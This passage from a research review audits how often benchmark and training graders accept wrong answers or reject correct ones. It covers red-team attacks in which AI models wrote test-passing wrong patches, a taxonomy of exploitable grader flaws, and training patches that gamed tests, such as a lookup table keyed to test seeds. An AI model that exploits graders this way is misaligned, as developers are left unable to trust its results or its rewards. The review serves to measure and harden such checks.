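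Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested more checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, using 8,000 responses labelled by GPT-4o, whose labels closely matched human labels on a sample. More than 99% of the answers that three rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but these checkers also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and up to 22% on a harder dataset. Math-Verify rejected 53% of correct answers to general science questions. Checkers also rejected correct answers more often when stronger models wrote them.

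Huang and colleagues then gave models only the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, of which about 17% were correct. The last two rows below show approximate error rates derived from the precision and recall they report.

| Checker | Responses | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, Cai and colleagues | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model, Cai and colleagues | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
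| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM, El Mansouri and colleagues | GSM8K, wrong answers made by changing numbers | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Reward model Llama3.1-8B-ORM, El Mansouri and colleagues | The same | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Huang and colleagues | Rejected by Math-Verify | About 3% | 41% |
| General-Verifier, trained for checking, Huang and colleagues | Rejected by Math-Verify | About 2% | 14% |

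The checkers in the table were tested on different responses, so the table can't be used to rank them. Four of the five models rejected right answers more often than they accepted wrong ones, which contradicts the common summary that rules reject too many right answers and models accept too many wrong ones.

Rule-based checkers can also accept many wrong answers. Aggarwal and colleagues studied problems whose answers are equations, matrices and other complex objects. They took 100 cases where Math-Verify accepted an answer and the AI model o3 rejected it, and 100 where o3 accepted and Math-Verify rejected. Two people judged each case, and the 168 on which they agreed became a test set. The model judged 158 of these (94%) correctly. Since 93 of the 168 answers were wrong and o3 made only ten mistakes, it must have rejected at least 83 wrong answers, all of which Math-Verify accepted.

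This result doesn't give a false positive rate, because Aggarwal and colleagues chose equal numbers of each kind of disagreement. It is also compatible with the 99% precision that Huang and colleagues measured, since their datasets consist mostly of problems with short answers.

### What determines the direction of the error

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker errs by accepting or rejecting too much depends on what it tests and who built it, not on whether it uses rules or a model. The evidence for answer checkers fits this. A checker that has to recognize the form of an answer tends to reject too many correct answers, because people and models can write the same answer in many ways. A checker that tests something weaker than correctness, as the cascade does with large numbers, accepts too many wrong ones. Test suites for code also apply fixed rules, yet they err mostly by accepting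 wrong programs.

Whether a reward model produces more false positives or more false negatives depends partly on the cut-off score the developer chooses for accepting an answer. El Mansouri and colleagues used a cut-off to convert continuous scores into a yes or no. Raising the cut-off can only reduce false positives and increase false negatives, so the error rates in the table apply to a reward model with a particular cut-off.

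Developers can also combine the two kinds of checker by sending only the answers that the rules reject to a model. Compared with rules alone, this can only lower the false negative rate and raise the false positive rate. Huang and colleagues trained a policy this way, and it averaged 57.3 on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0 with rules alone, though training took about a quarter longer. *StudyBench* uses the same design for its leaderboard but recommends only the rules as a training reward, even though they seem to reject most correct answers. That caution has some basis, because many AI judges accept certain meaningless inputs as correct.

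Testing a checker on rewrites of the reference answer can't reveal that the reference itself is wrong. Every faithful rewrite would also be wrong, and a checker that accepted them all would get a perfect score. Re-grading can catch some of these mistakes. The two AI models in Xu and colleagues' audit identified three questions with wrong reference answers.

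## Testing code graders by running wrong solutions

An auditor can check whether a code grader accepts wrong programs by writing some and running the grader's tests on them. The usual result is a hackability rate, the share of tasks where at least one wrong solution passes the tests.

### Why tests accept some wrong programs

A software task of the kind described earlier usually has two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the buggy code and should pass once someone fixes the bug. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and check that the fix has not broken anything else. A patch earns a reward of 1 if every test in both groups passes, and 0 otherwise.

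Each test runs the program on particular inputs and checks the result. Many programs give the right results on those inputs and wrong results on others, so a finite set of tests can't rule them all out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore defines the strength of a test suite as the range of plausible wrong behaviour it can reject.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, give an example from SymPy, an algebra library. In one mode, creating a point with real coordinates caused an error message about imaginary coordinates. An AI-written patch turned off the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. The patch removed the error and passed the tests, but it also made SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates.

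SWE-bench is more likely to accept wrong patches because it runs only the test files that the original developers changed when they fixed the bug. When Wang, Pradel and Liu ran all of each project's test files, 7.8% of the patches from three coding tools that had passed SWE-bench's tests failed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that these errors are systematic, since a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time.

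### Attacking the tests, step by step

Rajan's audit of SWE-bench Verified, introduced earlier, searches for wrong programs with a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, it went as follows:

1. The attacker, which could see the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, proposed up to three patches per task and rated its confidence in each.
2. Rajan ran the tests on the 127 patches with high confidence ratings. Twenty-five passed, on 14 of the 49 tasks.
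3. A program compared the text of these 25 patches with the reference. Five were the reference patch, apart from trivial differences in wording. On three tasks nothing else had passed, which left 11 tasks.
4. For the other 20 patches, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote scripts that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Each script ran twice with the reference patch, to exclude inputs whose results varied from run to run, and once with each candidate. Eighteen candidates gave a different result from the reference on at least one input.

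In the last step, called differential execution, all 11 remaining tasks had at least one patch that behaved differently, which gives the 22.4% rate reported earlier.

Rajan took the first 50 tasks in the dataset, which come from two of its 12 projects, and dropped one whose reference patch failed in the test setup. Even if we treat the remaining 49 as a random sample, the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 36% because there are so few tasks.

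### The rate depends on the attacker

The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked the same tests three times with the same prompt. It hacked 28, 29 and 28 tasks, which gives the 57.8% average reported earlier. Across the three runs it hacked 35 different tasks, or 71%, so the rate also grows with the number of attempts. When Rajan removed the reference excerpt from the prompt, the average fell to 32.0%. That setup may be closer to training, where a policy doesn't normally have access to the reference, although it may get far more attempts.

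A less aggressive search finds far fewer faulty graders. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier audit in which graders accepted wrong patches for only 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks (5.2%).

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) varied the attacker, its access to the tests and the tests themselves on 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where agents work at the command line. The table gives the share of tasks on which at least one of three attacks succeeded, before and after an automated procedure strengthened the graders.

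| Attacker | Original grader, tests hidden | Original grader, tests visible | Strengthened grader, tests hidden | Strengthened grader, tests visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3% | 95.1% | 12.7% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.6% | 98.0% | 12.7% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% | 100% | 17.6% | 71.6% |

With the original graders and hidden tests, the hackability rate ranges from 37% to 87% depending on the attacker. The rate therefore means little unless the auditor also reports the attacking model, what it could see and how many attempts it made. A rate measured with today's attacker may be too low for a more capable policy trained on the same tasks next year.

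A task can also fail to count as hackable because it is too hard. In Sonnet 5.5's first run, no patch passed the tests on 17 of the 49 tasks. Of the other 32, 28 were hackable, so the attacker usually found a loophole when it could pass the tests at all.

This makes it harder to check the audit by seeing whether ordinary models pass hackable tasks more often. Across 134 public submissions, models passed those 28 tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar rated difficulty. But the gap was almost as large, at 27.1 points, when Rajan instead compared the 32 tasks where the attacker had passed with the rest. Most of the gap therefore seems to reflect how easy the tests are to pass by any means, although pooling the three runs gave some evidence that loopholes add to it.

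### Why auditors need to run the code

Models that try to write a wrong patch sometimes write a correct one. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference, 28 of its 91 passing patches (31%) were the reference fix, including one it named "minimal true fix". When it could see the reference excerpt and knew what to avoid, only 6 of 141 (4%) were. If a bug is small, the shortest patch that passes may be the correct one, or the model may remember the fix from its training data. The first version of Rajan's audit, in June 2026, did not check for this and reported a rate of 28.6% for Sonnet 4 instead of 22.4%.

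Running the code matters even more when repairing a grader. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write new tests to block the exploits, then ran each test on the reference patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, the reference patch failed 65 (61.9%). Some of these tests imported code from the wrong place, and one required a function to do the opposite of what its documentation describes. Adding tests like these to a training task would deny reward to correct solutions.

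An AI judge then predicted whether each new test would block its exploit. Across four versions of the procedure, it said yes 92 times. Of the 61 yes predictions that could be checked by running the tests, 30 were wrong. In 14 of those cases the reference solution failed the test, and in the other 16 both the reference and the exploit passed. In the version without a reference check, the judge's predictions implied that seven of eight hackable tasks had been fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one.

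Checking that a grader accepts the reference answer is not enough either. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used coding models to generate 603 grading programs for office work, and all 603 gave the reference answer full marks. The researchers then corrupted the most important number in the finished documents for 38 tasks. Twenty-five graders still gave full marks, and the other 13 lowered the score by at most 10.7%. A new test should therefore pass a correct solution and fail the wrong one it is meant to catch. Rajan later applied both conditions to 23 hackable tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro V2, and got a working test for each.

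### Different from the reference, or wrong?

A patch can behave differently from the reference and still be a good solution, because most issues leave some choices open. In one of Rajan's examples, the issue described a problem with an empty list. The attacker's patch handled empty lists, while the reference handled any empty collection.

This is why the stricter count given earlier includes only differences on inputs that the issue describes (8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5). Counting only the Sonnet 4 patches that looked like real hacks when someone read them gives 8 of 49 tasks, or 16.3%.

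The stricter count also leaves out some real errors. Wang, Pradel and Liu found that 29.6% of the passing patches in their study behaved differently from the reference, and inspected 77 of these by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Like the SymPy patch, half of the 22 wrong patches did what the issue asked but broke something else. An input taken from the issue may not expose that kind of mistake. So for Sonnet 4, 8.2% is probably too low and 22.4% may be too high.

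In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) address the objection by writing new tests from the task description and keeping only those that the reference solution passes. If an AI agent's solution fails one of these tests, a second model checks whether the description requires the tested behaviour. Of 4,487 ordinary attempts that had passed the official tests on five benchmarks, 1,545 (34.4%) failed a valid new test.

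Even with this method, the results depend heavily on judgment. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing attempts. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from the same benchmark's leaderboard and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong, although 542 (40%) gave a different result from the reference on a requirement in the instructions. The two audits did not examine the same attempts, but they found differences at similar rates and seem to disagree mainly about which differences make a patch wrong. Rajan's final AI review covered only the 47 patches that two AI models had agreed were wrong. The review found 20 of these harmless and was inconclusive on 15. Rajan calls the 0.9% a lower bound.

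Yao and colleagues' own results also vary with the procedure. In a simpler version, they reused each new test on every other attempt at the same task without a fresh review. This version rejected 64.0% of passing DeepSWE attempts, but the full audit had rejected only about half of those. They attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions.

### Audits side by side

Some audits count tasks whose grader accepts a wrong solution, while others count wrong attempts that passed. Any attacker named below was trying to cheat, but Yao and colleagues examined attempts to solve the tasks properly.

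| Audit | Benchmark | What is counted | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan, Sonnet 4 attacking | SWE-bench Verified | Tasks | 11 of 49 | 22.4% |
| Rajan, Sonnet 5.5 attacking | SWE-bench Verified | Tasks | 28 or 29 of 49 | 57.8% |
| Rajan, Sonnet 5.5 attacking | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Tasks | 23 of 100 | 23% |
| Rajan, Sonnet 5.5 attacking | DeepSWE | Tasks | 9 of 112 | 8.0% |
| Rajan, Sonnet 5.5 attacking | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Tasks | 2 of 62 | 3.2% |
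| Zhong and colleagues, three models attacking | Five terminal benchmarks | Tasks, with duplicates | 323 of 1,968 | 16% |
| Zeng and colleagues, three models attacking | The same five | Tasks | 409 of 1,860 | 22% |
| Yao and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | Passing attempts | 61 of 805 | 7.6% |
| Yao and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro, before repair | Passing attempts | 219 of 751 | 29.2% |
| Yao and colleagues | DeepSWE | Passing attempts | 1,240 of 2,848 | 43.5% |

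The share of tasks that are hackable is much larger than the share of passing attempts that are wrong on SWE-bench Verified, but smaller on DeepSWE. DeepSWE tasks have many requirements, so an honest attempt can easily miss one that the tests don't cover. Rajan's attacker also had only one try with the tests hidden and one with them visible, and a hack counted only if it failed an extra test that the reference solution passed.

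The figures for the five terminal benchmarks come from *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) and from Zeng and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs. The attackers saw the task but not the tests. An AI judge separated hacks from real solutions, and a manual check of 49 hackable tasks found no mistakes. According to *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), some benchmarks share tasks, which accounts for the drop from 1,968 to 1,860.

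Zhong and colleagues report that 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (15%) are hackable, while Zeng and colleagues report 47 (53%), although both describe the same three attacking models and the same total of 3,632 hacking attempts. Bercovich and colleagues count 14. They began with 395 candidate tasks across five benchmarks and confirmed 331 after a second round of attacks, so the rule for confirming a hack may explain part of the gap. Until someone reconciles the counts, neither Zhong's nor Zeng's figure is reliable.

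SWE-Bench Pro V2 was still hackable after extensive repairs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the project, which repaired or removed 480 of 731 tasks. The engineers did not write new tests. The team removed 33 tasks because their tests were insufficient and repaired only one, by adding a single check, so any weak test suite that the review missed stayed weak. Rajan's 23% may also be too low, because another 35 of the 100 sampled tasks had a passing patch that the audit could not classify as correct or incorrect.

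The Terminal-Bench 4.1 result is more encouraging. The attacker could hack only 2 of 62 tasks, and only when it could read the tests. A more persistent attacker might hack more tasks.

### Kinds of flaw

Some hacks exploit weak tests for a single task, while others exploit the system that runs all the tests. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and sorted them into eight classes:

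- The agent and the grader share an environment.
- The agent can reach the answers.
- The grader runs code that the agent controls.
- Text in the response can manipulate an AI judge.
- The grader only looks for certain words or strings.
- The grading logic leaves out part of the task.
- The grader trusts results that the agent could have altered.
- The agent has more permissions than it needs.

A flaw in the shared system can make nearly every task in a benchmark hackable, but one fix may be enough for all of them. Weak tests usually have to be fixed task by task. An auditor should report the two kinds of flaw separately, because a rate of hackable tasks near 100% may come from a single shared mistake.

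Moving the grader to a separate environment removes many of the shared flaws. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, this step alone cut the share of tasks that Claude Opus 5 could hack from 87.3% to 47.1% when the model couldn't see the tests, but only from 100% to 99.0% when it could. In Bercovich and colleagues' collection, the most common type of hack was a program that passed the tests but contained no real logic. This type was found in 2,243 of the 3,632 attempts.

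### Wrong solutions without an attacker

Mutation testing makes small changes to a correct program and checks whether the tests fail. *CodeAssay* (2026), a programming benchmark, applied it to 185 tasks after a review had already strengthened many of the tests. The tests caught 3,311 of 4,008 altered programs, but on 154 tasks (83%), at least one altered program passed all the tests. That figure overstates the share of tasks with inadequate tests, because some changes don't affect what a program does.

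Altering correct solutions can also reveal grader flaws that attackers miss. Rajan corrupted the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks in 780 ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows. Graders on five tasks accepted clearly wrong results, mostly because their tolerances were too loose. One-shot attacks had hacked none of those tasks. An attacker looks for a shortcut to the reward, so it may never try an answer that is slightly wrong throughout.

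### When stronger tests reject correct solutions

New tests can be too strict, requiring a solution to resemble the reference. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that used AI to add tests to all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The researchers inspected the new tests and found that, in 53 tasks, some depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests.

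Zhong and colleagues had two AI models take turns on the tests for 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, one attacking them and the other repairing them. The success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks fell from 39% to 17%, but the pass rate of its ordinary attempts also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. Some of the lost passes may have been wrong solutions that the old tests accepted. Others were correct solutions that the repaired tests rejected, such as solutions to a statistics task that used a valid variation on the expected method.

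Zeng and colleagues largely avoided this loss by checking every repair against known correct solutions and a fresh attempt at the task. Claude Opus 5's ordinary attempts passed 93.1% of the time before hardening and 91.2% after it. Without these checks and a review of each repair, the pass rate fell to 71.2%.

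## Expert re-grading of tasks, tests and answer keys

Attacking a test suite can show that it accepts wrong solutions, but not that the tests check for requirements missing from the task or that the reference answer is wrong. To find these faults, specialists can read the task, grader and reference answer together and decide whether a fair grader would have given the same verdicts. Auditors often call a task with a serious fault "broken", even if its grader still judges some responses correctly.

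### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports an audit of the 731 public software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. People had checked these tasks before release. The share that frontier models passed rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter first checked each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times independently. They could run the tests and explore the surrounding code, which helped them tell a real gap in the instructions from one that a programmer could fill by looking at nearby files. A researcher then read the agents' summaries and made the final judgment. This review marked 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, as broken.

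In parallel, five experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks. They formed their own view from the instructions, tests and reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis. They marked 249 of them as broken, which is 34.1% of the full benchmark.

The flaws were mostly of four kinds:

- Overly strict tests require implementation details that the instructions don't mention.
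- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests check and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions pass.
- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Low-coverage tests cause false positives, while the other three flaws mostly cause false negatives.

The engineers' categories overlapped with those from the agents' review in 74% of cases. The largest gap was on low-coverage tests, which engineers picked as the main problem in 9.4% of all 731 tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. OpenAI concludes that the agents' review was conservative, since engineers more often gave a task several labels. The agents may also be worse at noticing what a test suite leaves out.

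### The tasks that nobody reviewed

Both percentages are calculated as if the 445 unflagged tasks were sound, although no engineer reviewed them. If a tenth of those tasks are broken, the engineers' figure rises from 34% to 40%. OpenAI's overall estimate of about 30% is therefore closer to a minimum, provided the reviewers were right about the flagged tasks. Engineers could have estimated how many broken tasks the filter missed by reviewing a random sample of the unflagged ones.

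Filters of this kind can miss many broken tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0, where 28 of 89 tasks needed fixing despite human review and exploit testing before release. An AI audit had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%, which implies that it flagged 35 tasks, 20 of which needed repair, and missed 8 others that did. The true recall is probably lower, because the audit helped to decide which tasks to repair. If OpenAI's filter missed the same share of broken tasks, about 48% of SWE-Bench Pro would count as broken by the engineers' standard.

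Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 tasks when they built SWE-Bench Pro V2, and repaired or removed 480 of them (66%). Many of the repairs were routine maintenance. For 223 tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, for example to stop running unrelated tests. Excluding problems with the grading setup and a few miscellaneous edits, 212 tasks (29%) had a faulty instruction or inadequate tests. In 141 of these, the tests required something the instructions never stated.

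To check repaired instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new text alone. The repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. In one task, the tests required the name "Sample", where a reasonable reading of the instructions gave "Sample.app". No model had solved this task before the repair, but all five systems tested afterwards solved it.

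Expert reading seems much less reliable for finding tests that are too weak. Dan and colleagues gave insufficient tests as the main defect in only 34 tasks (4.7%), yet the attacks described earlier succeeded on 23% of sampled tasks after the repairs. Similarly, Rajan found four wrong solutions among 142 passing attempts on Terminal-Bench 2, and the repaired version fixes none of the weaknesses that let them pass. An engineer can easily spot when a test uses a function name that the instructions don't mention, but to notice a missing test, they have to imagine a wrong program that would pass.

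### Auditing only the tasks that models fail

OpenAI's earlier audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), examined the 138 of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked any issue they raised.

The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests were too strict. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the issue, so a correct solution that used another name crashed. In another 26, the tests checked functionality that the description left out. For example, one code change had fixed three bugs in SymPy, and the tests covered all three, but the task description included only one. The remaining seven had other problems.

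At least 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks were flawed, though the news site The Decoder reported that figure for the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 often failed them, and tests that reject correct solutions cause such failures, so such tests are far more common in the sample than in the benchmark as a whole. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500. That is a minimum, since the audit did not cover the other 362. However, o3 consistently passed those, so their tests accept at least some model-written solutions.

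The same selection makes false positives easy to miss. A task whose tests accept wrong solutions is easy to pass, so most such tasks are probably among the 362.

A model's success doesn't prove that a task is fair either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the software it was working on, so rewarding that solution would partly reward memory.

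### Wrong answer keys

Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and models correctly answer 80% of the rest but never match a wrong key. Of 1,000 questions, models are marked wrong on 190 with a right key and all 50 with a wrong key. A benchmark made up of these 240 questions has wrong keys for 21% of them.

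Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed so that current models would fail, seems to have suffered from this. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of these agents and independent experts to check the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes per question and did not have to fully check accuracy. A later check by the benchmark's makers found an error rate of 18%.

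Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. Experts judged the question, answer and worked solution separately, and also saw whether several AI models reproduced the official answer. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For flawed questions, two expert teams independently proposed repairs and a third group decided on the final version, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The validity of the other 689 remained uncertain.

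Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score, so they don't show that 46% of the answer keys were wrong. The models' results give a better estimate. On text-only questions where the problem or answer changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, a gain of 38 points. Across all text-only questions, it rose by 10 points. If the unchanged questions contributed nothing to that gain, about 26% of text-only questions had a change that could affect the score. The same calculation for the other six models in the comparison gives 24% to 29%.

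The large gains suggest that many revisions fixed real errors. But the experts had seen AI models' answers, so some revised keys may only match the answers models tend to produce. The experts also couldn't settle every question. Among questions that failed the first check, they marked 37% of mathematics answers wrong and left about two-thirds of physics answers uncertain.

Careful vetting before release doesn't prevent such errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones.

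In training, the main problem with a wrong answer key is usually that correct answers get no reward, because the policy is unlikely to produce the particular wrong answer in the key.

### Errors in formal statements

Lean's proof checker is far more reliable than an answer key, but it only checks that a proof establishes the statement as written. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total.

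Some programs look for common mistakes in translating mathematics into Lean. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, and 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, so a formula can mean something different than it does in ordinary mathematics. When a program finds a division, it tries to prove that the divisor can't be zero and reports a problem if it fails. Other programs search for counterexamples or for contradictory assumptions, which make a theorem trivial because any conclusion follows from them.

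The programs produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a mechanical proof of the fault. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn against reading these counts as error rates, because several versions contain the same problems and many findings are only warnings. Half of the proven faults also come from one dataset, ProverBench, and are improper axioms, which a prover can cite instead of proving the theorem. FormalMath, the largest dataset, had about one proven fault for every 39 problems.

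These programs can't check whether a statement means the same thing as the original problem. Language models can help, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the translation errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct.

Mistranslations can make rewards either impossible or too easy to earn. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two AI provers on 20 statements that were impossible to prove, neither solved any. After corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. An AI system called Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the version it solved was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

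### From benchmarks to training environments

Training environments contain many more tasks than benchmarks, are mostly private, and often come from outside vendors. Their error rates could be higher than those of benchmarks, because a developer may collect training tasks automatically and never have an expert read most of them. A public benchmark has thousands of users who can report its faults.

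The original SWE-bench gives some idea of what unscreened tasks look like. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of its tasks, chosen at random, with three reviewers per task. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, and OpenAI filtered out 68.3% for this or other reasons.

That figure is probably too high, because one reviewer's objection was enough to remove a task. If each reviewer independently objected to 15% of sound tasks, the procedure would remove 39% of them. The reviewers also missed faults. The 2026 audit found flaws in at least 82 of the 500 tasks they had approved.

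Other estimates for training tasks differ widely, as do the tasks, standards and reviewers behind them. Liu and colleagues used an AI agent, which found tests of behaviour the task didn't mention in only 7% of their training tasks. Gupta and Joshi report unreliable labels in some training data. They give error rates of about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of judgments on steps in mathematical solutions, and 62% for a sample of tasks that involve turning questions into database queries.

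Error rates could also be lower in training than in benchmarks. Benchmark makers want hard tasks, which are more likely to have wrong answer keys and unfair tests, whereas developers often drop training tasks that the policy never solves. This removes many tasks that are impossible to pass but keeps those with loopholes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tasks have tests that no solution can pass, and another 100 accept wrong solutions. Dropping tasks with no successes cuts the broken share from 30% to 12.5%, but all the remaining broken tasks can reward wrong solutions. Most broken benchmark tasks reject correct solutions, so the share of broken tasks in a benchmark is a poor guide to how often training rewards wrong ones.

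The closest public evidence on that question comes from open training sets. Besides the rates of 6.9% and 5.4% given earlier, Rajan checked 384 rewarded attempts from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces and found nine wrong fixes, so the error rate in that sample is at least 2.3%. In two of the nine, the tests checked only unrelated work from the same code change, so a patch could ignore the issue and still earn full reward. AI models made the final judgments in all three audits, and none of the data came from a frontier lab's private environments. A lab could measure its own rate by having engineers re-grade a random sample of training tasks, including some that its automated filter passed.

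## Audits of graded episodes in training runs

Expert reviews of tasks and attacks on test suites reveal mistakes that a grader could make. To find out which mistakes training has rewarded, someone has to examine graded attempts that a developer trained on. Rajan did this for open collections of coding work, where anyone can rerun the code. Frontier labs keep their training episodes private, and most of the figures they publish are counts of suspicious behaviour, not of wrong rewards.

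### How 873 rewarded patches became 60 wrong fixes

Rajan's largest audit used the SWE-smith collection, whose makers released the 5,016 trajectories they had used to train a coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. They kept a trajectory only if its final patch passed the task's tests, so the tests served as the reward. They created each task by inserting a bug into working software, and the reference solution removes that bug.

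Rajan recovered the final patch from 3,973 trajectories and found that 280 matched the reference. From the rest, Rajan took one trajectory per task in 12 software projects and compared its patch with the reference by differential execution, again using scripts written by a Claude model. This gave a usable result for 873 patches.

| Result | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
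| Differs on an input the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 judged it wrong | 60 | 6.9% |
| Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both judged it wrong | 56 | 6.4% |
| At least one of them judged it wrong | 92 | 10.5% |

The share fell from 19.4% to 6.9% after Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 patches. For each one, it read the issue, the agent's patch, the reference patch and the script's results, and applied a fixed rubric. It judged 60 patches wrong and 91 harmless, and could not decide about 18. The harmless ones mostly differed from the reference in things such as output order, formatting or random draws. In 15 of them, the reference conflicted with the issue, and the agent had followed the issue more closely. If all 18 undecided patches were wrong, the share would be 8.9%.

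Sonnet 5.5 then reviewed the same patches without seeing those verdicts. It agreed that 56 of the 60 were wrong and judged another 32 wrong, so the two models disagreed on 36 of the 169 patches. Assuming every patch is either wrong or not, one model erred in each disagreement, so they misjudged an average of at least 18 patches each. The 95% interval around 6.9% runs from 5.4% to 8.7%, but it doesn't account for this uncertainty in the verdicts.

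A fresh instance of Opus 5.5 reviewed 40 of the patches and agreed with the original Opus review on 90% of them. This agreement is weak evidence because two instances of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. No person labelled any of the 169 cases. Running code provides better evidence. For 55 of the 60 patches, an automated procedure produced a new test that the reference passes and the agent's patch fails. Such a test proves that the two behave differently, but someone still has to decide whether the difference matters.

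The reviewers could clear a patch but could not add one to the list. This stops an AI reviewer from inventing a failure, but the 361 patches that differed only on inputs outside the issue never got a review. In the study by Wang, Pradel and Liu described earlier, half of the patches confirmed as wrong did what the issue asked but broke something else. If one in ten of the 361 were wrong in this way, the total would rise from 6.9% to 11%.

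The wrong fixes vary a lot. One recognized the random seeds that the tests used and returned answers from a table the agent had written. Another removed security checks from a login service. A third was supposed to load 589 components for reading different file formats and languages, but loaded 400. The agent that wrote the answer table was plainly working around the tests, and the one that loaded 400 components may just have done incomplete work, but both got the reward.

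### How far the open results carry over

Rajan's audit of R2E-Gym compared 485 patches in five projects. On inputs that the issue described, 81 (16.7%) differed from the reference, and Opus 5.5 judged 26 (5.4%) to be wrong fixes. Sonnet 5.5 confirmed 25 of these. In one, a web framework set a cookie for every subdomain even when the user had turned that behaviour off.

The reference solutions in R2E-Gym are real code changes, which often add features that a programmer could build in many ways. As a result, 59% of the patches differed from the reference only outside the issue, compared with 41% in SWE-smith. More of the R2E-Gym patches therefore went unreviewed, so the small gap between 5.4% and 6.9% doesn't show that R2E-Gym's tests are better.

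The 2.3% rate for Open-SWE-Traces is even harder to compare. Rajan used simpler scripts there, and a patch reached the final review only if two AI models both called it wrong. The models disagreed on another eight patches. Counting all eight as wrong would raise the rate to 4.4% (17 of 384), so the difference in procedure could explain much of the apparent difference between the collections.

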